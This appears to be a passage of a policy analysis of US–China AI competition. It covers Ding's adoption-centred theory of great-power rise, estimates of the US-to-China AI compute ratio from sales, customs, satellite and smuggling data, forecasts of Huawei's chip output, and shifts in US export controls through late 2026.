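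Chan's list fits Kimi K3 better. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that this access was vital to training the model. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to the new limits on foreign data centres and to the American labs' measures against distillation.

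Kimi K3 shows that Chinese labs can stay close when they can rent American chips. The models these labs train in 2027 will be better evidence of how well they do without those chips.

### Tests for the end of 2028

Chan writes about the medium and long term and Huang about "a few years time", so neither has made a forecast that anyone can score on 31 December 2028, but their arguments imply some. If DeepSeek's researchers are right about distillation, the best Chinese model on that date should at least match the best American model of March 2028. Chinese developers should also have trained a near-frontier model mainly on Chinese chips, and Huawei should be selling many AI systems abroad because popular Chinese models run well on them.

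A short lag alone would not settle the argument, because the AI Futures Project, which expects the American compute lead to last, also predicts a lag of three to six months if enforcement is weak. The two views imply different lags only if the controls hold. If Washington enforces the November rule and the labs limit distillation, a lag of more than a year at the end of 2028 would be strong evidence against the fast-follower argument, and a lag of nine months or less would be strong evidence for it.

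Huang could be right about Huawei even if Chinese models fell further behind. The evidence would count against him if, two years after the rule took effect, Chinese developers still needed Nvidia chips for their largest training runs and few foreign customers wanted Huawei's.

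## The case that adoption matters more than the frontier

The two cases so far rest mainly on who leads in chips and models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this focus is mistaken. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen by using new technologies throughout their economies, and that inventing them first has mattered much less.

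Ding applied the argument to AI in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). American security circles, he wrote, picture a sprint of a few years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a finish line that one country crosses first. He expects a "diffusion marathon" instead. (Diffusion is his word for adoption.)

### General-purpose technologies and the skills that spread them

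Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which almost every industry can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that no country can easily monopolize all the inventions in such a technology. The productivity gains come from firms across the economy using it. Over decades, higher productivity pays for armed forces and foreign influence.

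Ding thinks skills largely determine which country adopts a new technology best. A country needs many engineers who can make the technology work in ordinary firms more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. These engineers also carry information between the industry that makes the technology and those that use it, so each learns what the other needs.

The rival theory is that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, known as leading sectors. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who describes the route to dominance as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised the idea, according to a 2024 IMF review of Ding's book. On this theory, a country should fund cutting-edge research and keep the results from its rivals. Ding sees the same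 thinking behind American export controls on AI chips.

Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution is usually credited to its cotton mills and steam engines. Ding instead credits the spread of machinery through many industries, which Britain managed because it had many mechanics who could build and repair machines. France had excellent scientists but fewer such mechanics.

Before the First World War, Germany dominated the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers, who used machine tools to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and to American colleges, which trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. He thinks electricity came too late to explain America's rise. In an interview that Climateer Invest's *China vs. USA* (2026) reposted from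 the South China Morning Post, he notes that electrification did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo.

### How Japan kept up in electronics and fell behind

Japan is the most useful case for AI because it separates making a technology from using it. By the 1980s Japan was very strong in semiconductors and consumer electronics and had an aggressive industrial policy. If leading sectors determined economic leadership, Japan should have threatened America's, as many people expected at the time. Instead, its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

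To explain this, Ding divides the economy into industries that produced information technology and industries that used it intensively. He then compares Japan and America on total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, in each group. Japan's productivity grew about as fast as America's in the industries that produced the technology, but far more slowly in those that used it intensively.

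An example with invented numbers shows why heavy users of IT matter more than its producers. Suppose IT producers make up 5 percent of each economy and their productivity grows by 10 percent a year in both countries. That adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points to national productivity growth. Heavy users make up 40 percent of each economy. If their productivity grows by 2 percent a year in one country and 0.5 percent in the other, they add 0.8 points in the first and 0.2 in the second. The totals are 1.3 and 0.7 points. To match the first country's total through its IT producers alone, the second country would have to raise their productivity growth from 10 to 22 percent a year.

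Japan also had a property crash and a banking crisis in the 1990s, and Ding claims only that weak adoption was part of the problem. The split between producers and users supports him, since a general slump should have hurt both groups. But the banking crisis could also explain the split, because it probably did more harm to firms that sold at home than to electronics exporters.

Ding supports the case studies with statistical analysis, according to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary of the book from the Elliott School at his own university. But three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and an era's decisive technology is easier to identify afterwards than at the time.

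### China's bet on adoption

Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing AGI. In his April testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026, also published by Brookings), he says that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and services, rather than AGI.

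Adoption abroad is going well for China. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models there by March 2026. It describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

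In the physical world, China's advantage is in production. Chan notes that the Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies have some of the best robot software and the leading self-driving systems, but he thinks they may struggle to manufacture on the same scale.

According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage that rivals cannot overcome, while China is betting that a model 90 percent as capable and much cheaper will win most of the work. China is also betting that countries which build on its systems will take on its technical standards and rules for data. The bank sees a weakness in China's approach because open-weight models earn their developers little. Some Chinese companies have begun to restrict access to their best models for this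 reason.

This claim about foreign customers differs from Ding's, which is about adoption at home. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent. On Ding's theory, this benefits the United States because an American company becomes more productive, and it hardly matters who built the model. China gains influence on JPMorganChase's account. Both could be true, but download counts are evidence only for the claim about China's influence.

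China's main policy for adoption at home is the AI+ (or "AI Plus") initiative, which Premier Li Qiang introduced in March 2024. Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for it in August 2025. They call for adoption of AI agents and "smart terminals" (devices with AI built in) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. DW lists industry, services, health care and governance among the sectors covered, and expected the government to start carrying out the plan in 2026.

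China's 2027 AI adoption target falls within the forecast period, but meeting it would not prove much. If new phones with built-in assistants count toward it, China could get most of the way there through ordinary phone upgrades, with little effect on productivity.

China's strategy is also weak evidence that adoption matters more than the frontier. Chan attributes it partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of compute and capital. A country that can't buy enough chips to lead at the frontier has good reason to compete on adoption, even if the frontier matters more.

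### Which country is ahead in adoption

On deployment, China "may already be years ahead", according to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), which points to its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* is more doubtful, because the surveys it compares contradict one another:

| Survey | Measure | China (%) | United States (%) |
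|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83 | 65 |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56 (Greater China) | 57 (North America) |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use AI for work | 25 (Greater China) | 15 (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4 | 26.3 |

The newest of these figures dates from November 2025, and adoption has been rising quickly. The Microsoft figures imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, so China has 2.6 times as many users even though the American share is much higher. The share matters more for Ding's theory, because productivity depends on how much of the economy uses the technology.

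China's clearest lead is in robots. CSIS counts about 2 million factory robots operating in China in 2024, against 394,000 in the United States. But Ding warns against judging a country by its best industries. He calls the excitement about China's electric cars a "leading sector" trap, since AI can improve electric cars but electric cars do little for AI. He asks instead whether a small business in an inland province like Qinghai, or in Iowa, can use what the top labs produce.

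Ding has long rated China poorly by that test. In his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he said that a focus on adoption shows China to be "far from being a science and technology superpower". In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he cites the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. CSIS likewise finds that Chinese firms use relatively little cloud computing, which makes it harder to roll out AI widely.

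Ding also doubts that Beijing can fix this by decree. Central planning can build high-speed railways, he says, but small firms take up a general-purpose technology through market forces. He cites the Soviet Union, which produced inventions but lacked the markets to spread them. So a reader can accept his whole theory and still expect the United States to come out ahead.

Adoption also depends on compute, as Parrack's argument about AI workers implies. JPMorganChase points out that serving millions of users can take more computing power than training the model. Cheap, efficient models reduce China's disadvantage here, but if demand for AI grows fast enough, the chip shortage will limit adoption too.

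### When a technology matters before it spreads

Electricity did little for a country's productivity until its factories used it. Some AI systems may not need wide adoption to have an effect. A model that automates AI research can work inside its developer's own data centres, and a model that finds software flaws can be dangerous even if only one intelligence agency has it. Although JPMorganChase emphasises adoption, it thinks Anthropic's Mythos could widen gaps in cyber capability "overnight".

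The armed forces and intelligence agencies may adopt AI faster than the economy does. A cyber unit could start using a new model within months, while small firms might take decades to reorganise around it. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* treats adoption in national security organisations and adoption in the economy as separate contests, and argues that being first to the frontier is not enough to win.

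There is a good case that adoption matters more even in cyber operations. JPMorganChase expects China to develop a model comparable to Mythos, so America's advantage may be brief. Defence also depends on adoption, because a model that finds flaws protects power grids, banks and hospitals only if the organisations that run them install the fixes. America has many such organisations, and some are much better at security than others.

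The reply is weaker for AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, the leader may be further ahead by the time a rival matches the leader's last model, even if nobody outside the company adopts anything. Better AI models would not need the factories, trials and trained staff that discoveries in other fields would still need before adding much to national power, at least while the developer was using the models to build still better ones.

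Segal thinks the effect of AI on geopolitics depends on whether models keep improving predictably as developers add compute and data. If they do, he writes, AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics. If advanced models also help to build their successors, the gap between the AI powers and everyone else could become permanent. Middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that adoption will matter at least as much as innovation. Ding's historical cases cannot settle whether it will, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do research on itself.

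The Chinese government does not seem to be preparing for a race to AGI. War on the Rocks finds little public evidence that it sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. Beijing may be wrong about the threat, though, and it might not say so publicly if it were worried.

### How much could change by the end of 2028

If the adoption view is right, AI will shift the balance of power only slightly by the end of 2028, whichever country has the better models. Suppose wider use of AI gave one country an extra percentage point of productivity growth every year, which would be a large effect. Its economy would be about 2 percent bigger after two years than it would otherwise have been, and about 35 percent bigger after 30 years.

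The evidence up to May 2026 fits this. JPMorganChase found that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment had not yet appeared across the whole economy. It also found no decisive, observable shift in the military balance between the major powers, although AI was gradually improving intelligence, logistics and decision-making.

The clearest disagreement is with Anthropic, which expects a large American lead to bring leverage over Beijing and deter aggression. If the adoption view is right, even a two-year lead at the end of 2028 would have changed little by then. A cyberattack that only the leading country could carry out, and that forced a rival to back down, would be strong evidence against this view. So would a surge in one country's productivity soon after its labs pulled ahead.

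Two years without a large shift in great-power relations would be much weaker evidence for the adoption view, because those relations usually change slowly anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of no large shift by the end of 2028 is 95 percent if the adoption view is right and 80 percent if the sprint view is right. Someone who starts out undecided between the two and sees no large shift should move only from 50 to 54 percent confidence in the adoption view. If a large shift does happen, the same person should become 80 percent confident in the sprint view.

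## How large the US compute lead is at the end of 2026

Neither the United States nor China publishes a count of its AI chips, so every compute ratio is an estimate. Most estimates from late 2026 put American compute at six to eleven times China's. Estimates of the American share of world compute differ fairly little, but the Chinese share is much harder to estimate because smugglers hide their shipments and cloud companies do not say how many chips they rent to Chinese customers. The ratios also differ because some analysts count the chips in a country, some count the chips its companies use, and some measure how fast those chips can read their memory.

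### Counting from sales and customs records

A few companies design nearly all AI chips, and most of them report their sales to shareholders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) used such reports to count China's legal purchases. It then added rough estimates of the chips that Chinese companies made, smuggled in or rented abroad. It converted each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's.

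| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14 percent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. In a companion article, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the compute China would need to train and run its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is within a factor of ten.

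A reader of the article pointed to another check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.) An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers. The official figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, excluding rented ones, is 1.8 million.

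Many of the chips counted as Chinese came from Taiwan. RAND reported that a front company had obtained about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) from TSMC for Huawei, enough for about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910C, which contains two dies. Together these chips would need 1.9 million dies, so the TSMC order could have supplied all of them. China's stock of Huawei chips is therefore weak evidence of how many it can make by itself.

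Epoch AI's explorer of chip imports, released in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production to count AI compute by country. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes, a ratio of about 7.2. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement in Dallas that the American share was only half in 2025.

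Each shipment should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's customs records, and a mismatch can point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country, so the mismatch is suggestive at best.

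*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used an older method, adding up the performance of known AI supercomputers, and arrived at the familiar shares of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. These figures date from spring 2025 and leave out any machine its owner has kept secret.

### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the site has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

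Satellite images don't show chips, so analysts look at the cooling equipment. AI chips give off a lot of heat, and the number and size of the cooling towers indicate how much power a building can use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) classifies two of the site's three zones as AI facilities partly because the third lacks this kind of cooling. Spinning fans leave coloured streaks in a satellite image, which shows that the building is running. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above one building's towers but not above a newer building, which still had a crane over it. By 12 May, the newer building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

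The analysts then convert power into compute, using Huawei's disclosures and the efficiency of the Huawei chips available at the time. By August three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. A fourth should open around 22 December and raise the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI inferred that date from a local government's announcement in September that the building had passed a completion step, allowing three months to install the servers.

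Converting power to compute is the weakest step, since newer chips would do more work with the same power. But Epoch AI would have to be wrong by a factor of 14 for Horinger to equal Colossus 2.

The ratio of 14 is for the largest sites, so the national ratio may be different. Horinger holds only about 4 percent of the compute that ChinaTalk places inside China, and the rest is spread over many sites. Comparing the largest sites matters more for training, which is easiest when all the chips are in one place.

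Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of world AI compute at around 11 percent, measured in gigawatts. China's share of actual computing capacity should be lower, because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of computation.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling at 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The estimate combines two calculations and covers only chips that entered China.

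One estimate starts from chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. The larger is the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but nobody has shown that publicly.

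Epoch AI discounts the allegations for error and then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, a assumption influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Most of the width of the interval comes from this assumption. As an invented example, suppose investigators found that 130,000 of the missing H100-equivalents had reached China. The true total would be 520,000 if they detect a quarter of the traffic, 1.3 million if they detect a tenth and about 160,000 if they detect four-fifths.

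The other calculation starts from the black market inside China, where reporters have found dealers who sell restricted chips fairly openly. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each sells a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the calculation based on missing chips.

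The final estimate averages random draws from the two calculations, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this narrows the interval. The narrowing would be reasonable if the calculations' errors were independent, but both use some of the same cases and press reports, so the interval is probably too narrow.

Other estimates agree with Epoch AI's, though not independently. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its black-market calculation. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary published in December, says that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips are in Chinese hands. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 560,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median, but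 the commentary does not explain how the $10 billion was estimated.

Procurement records give much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Unaccredited suppliers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. These records show that restricted chips reach institutions with ties to the Chinese state, but they don't help estimate the total.

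Smuggling alone can greatly change the ratio of US to Chinese compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. If the United States had 72 percent of a world total of 20 million, or 14.4 million, it would have about nine times as much compute as China at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, 7.3 times at the median and five times at the top. Epoch AI has not extended its smuggling estimate to 2026. The Supermicro case and others may have disrupted the trade, and it is not clear how much new smuggling has replaced what was lost.

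### Rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up 36 percent of China's compute, which makes them the largest part of its count and also the least certain. It listed the known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the result to allow for those it had missed. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle.

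The cloud companies know how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share it was, none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that the main American cloud providers have about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Each 1 percent of the providers' compute rented to Chinese customers is 160,000 H100-equivalents, or about twice as much as Horinger has.

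The American government may not know either. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, a practice that Kimi K3 had drawn attention to (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The licences that the Commerce Department began requiring in November may produce better figures.

Chinese developers can probably use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but a reader objected. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so their distance from the developer matters little. Moonshot's reliance on foreign data centres to train Kimi K3 is further evidence that any count of the compute available for Chinese models should include rented chips.

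### Why the estimates run from six to eleven

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan (2026), gives the most useful recent estimate because it reports the US-to-China compute ratio on several measures. For the top five developers, it estimates a ratio of about 10, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. The table compares its figures with Epoch AI's.

| What is counted | US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Question it suits |
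|---|---|---|
| Chips by location (Pilz and Khan) | 11 | Which government could seize the chips or shut them down? |
| Top five developers (Pilz and Khan) | 10 | Who can train the best models? |
| Chips by user (Pilz and Khan) | 8.1 | How much AI work can each country's organisations do now? |
| Compute added since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 7.2 | Where have the world's AI chips gone? |
| Memory bandwidth (Pilz and Khan) | 6.2 | How many people or AI agents can each country serve? |

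The ratio of US to Chinese compute is lower when counted by user than by location because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute at home and the United States has 11. If rented chips make up a third of what Chinese companies use, they use 1.5 units in total, and the ratio is 11 ÷ 1.5, or 7.3. American companies also use chips abroad, which would bring the ratio back up towards 8.1.

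Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read from its memory. A model has to read its parameters from memory to write each token, and the chip often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance but reads memory about 1.2 times as fast. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought are equivalent to 224,000 H100s by arithmetic and about 1.8 million by bandwidth. Measuring by bandwidth affects Parrack's argument about AI workers, which uses a ratio of US to Chinese compute of nine. With a ratio of 6.2 instead, the 17-fold American advantage in a calculation like his falls to about 11-fold.

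The ratio of 10 for the top five developers is far above Parrack's 3.5 for one leading lab on each side. Both could be right if America has several very large developers and China has only one or two.

The difference between Epoch AI's ratio by location, 7.2, and Pilz and Khan's 11 is harder to explain. The estimates may be for different dates, which would matter because American companies have been adding chips very quickly, and they may treat smuggled chips differently. The ratio is also very sensitive to China's share. If the American share is 72 percent, a Chinese share of 10 percent gives 7.2 and a share of 6.5 percent gives 11, so a disagreement over 3.5 percent of the world's chips is enough to account for the whole difference.

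All these figures use the chips' specifications, so they probably overstate China's position. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Huawei's chips and software perform as advertised. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia, which suggests that the Chinese alternatives were scarce, worse in practice or both. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones, because Nvidia won't service them.

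Much larger ratios usually compare a single year's production. Citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Huawei would probably make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. The United States would then make 50 to 100 times as much as Huawei. This ratio leaves out every other Chinese chipmaker and all the chips that China already has, imports or rents, so it is a poor guide to the current balance. It is more relevant to what would happen if China had to rely on Huawei alone.

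The ratio by user is the best starting point for forecasting what Chinese companies can do, and about eight is a reasonable estimate of it for the end of 2026. Pilz and Khan's interval for the top developers, 6 to 18, is wider than the spread between the measures in the table. If the ratio by user is uncertain in the same proportion, its 80 percent interval is about 5 to 15.

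## Where the compute ratio could go by the end of 2028

The compute ratio by user, about eight at the end of 2026, could rise or fall by the end of 2028, depending on how many AI chips China can make and how many American ones its companies can buy, smuggle or rent.

### What limits Chinese chip output

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. China struggles to make enough of either.

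Without ASML's best lithography machines, SMIC can't print transistors as densely as TSMC. Epoch AI finds in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that SMIC's best mass-produced process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030. Nvidia also plans to stack two layers of logic in 2028, two years before Huawei does, which would widen the gap to nearly four times.

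The next problem is factory yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Huawei's 910C chip used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the 950, uses two of about 400. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a number invented for illustration, 26 percent of the larger dies would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones, so a wafer of the smaller dies would produce 70 percent more usable silicon.

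Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank the dies. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The smaller dies make the 950 a weaker chip. When Huawei published its plans, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the 950 has less processing power than the 910C.

Memory is the tightest limit for now. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun producing it in quantity, so Huawei has relied on a foreign stockpile. The United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024 but did not enforce them for a month, during which Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They put China's total foreign supply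 at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. They also note that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks for looser rules on HBM but not on lithography machines, which suggests that Chinese officials see the same bottleneck.

### How much Huawei will make

In December 2025, McGuire compared Huawei's projected output with Nvidia's by multiplying the number of chips each company would make by the computing power of each chip. His best-known figures, which match the ones Anthropic cites, put Huawei's total at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. They come from the more generous of his two cases, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its total is under 3 percent of Nvidia's and falls to 1 percent by 2027.

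Huawei's share falls even though its production doubles, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by late 2027, up from five times in 2025. He also assumes that Nvidia makes 50% more chips each year.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then have just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, that figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computation out of each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 99 to one.

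Epoch AI uses the same numbers to get its figure of 11 percent for heavy memory smuggling. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would have as much HBM as Nvidia, but its chips would still provide only a ninth as much compute with it.

SemiAnalysis is often cited on the optimistic side because it thinks SMIC can make plenty of logic dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. But they did not expect it to have that much memory. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM that year, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

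| Forecast | Assumption about memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, baseline | Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| McGuire, median case | Not modelled separately | 1 million |
| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM, foreign stockpile, smuggling and slower memory | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, generous case | Not modelled separately | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues, upper case | No shortage of HBM | Over 5 million |

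The forecasts differ mainly over memory. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, which is almost the same as the SemiAnalysis baseline. Another 430,000 use the old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 use a slower and cheaper kind of memory. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. Patel and colleagues had dismissed the slower memory as unsuitable for serving the leading models at scale. Huawei got around the problem by designing a chip for the stage of inference in which the model reads the prompt, which needs less bandwidth than writing the answer.

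Even 5 million 910Cs would not have brought Huawei close to Nvidia. McGuire cites DeepSeek's finding that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, so 5 million would equal about 3 million H100s, or 13 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026.

*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic. It expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and for the newest class of HBM in 2028. Part of its evidence is that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold in a little over two years, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, puts that revenue at $7.5 billion for all of 2025. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Huawei earned most of the year's revenue in one quarter. Revenue is also a weak measure of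 computing power when buyers have few alternatives, because a seller can raise prices.

Huawei looks better on memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a Huawei 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind on performance through 2030.

By these estimates, Nvidia is making about 25 times as much compute as Huawei, but American companies have only about eight times as much as Chinese companies. Other Chinese chipmakers and older stocks account for part of the difference. Most of the rest comes from American chips that Chinese companies have imported, smuggled or rented, and Washington can influence how many more they get.

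### From the H200 to the November rule

The US government loosened its chip export controls before later tightening them. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, so that the government would review licence applications case by case rather than refuse them by default. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government also negotiated a 25 percent share of the revenue, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*.

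The H200 decision could have changed the ratio more than anything Huawei does before 2028. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 3 million would also exceed the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are available to China in total. But in spring 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that shipments had stalled in "regulatory limbo", and Beijing was pressing its companies to buy Chinese chips.

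On 31 May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a site outside the country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement dated from 2023. It covered shipments to Chinese-owned companies but did not stop them from renting chips that someone else owned.

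The Megaspeed affair then turned weak enforcement into a scandal. In early November, leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, an executive at the cloud company Megaspeed. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, reports followed that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November.

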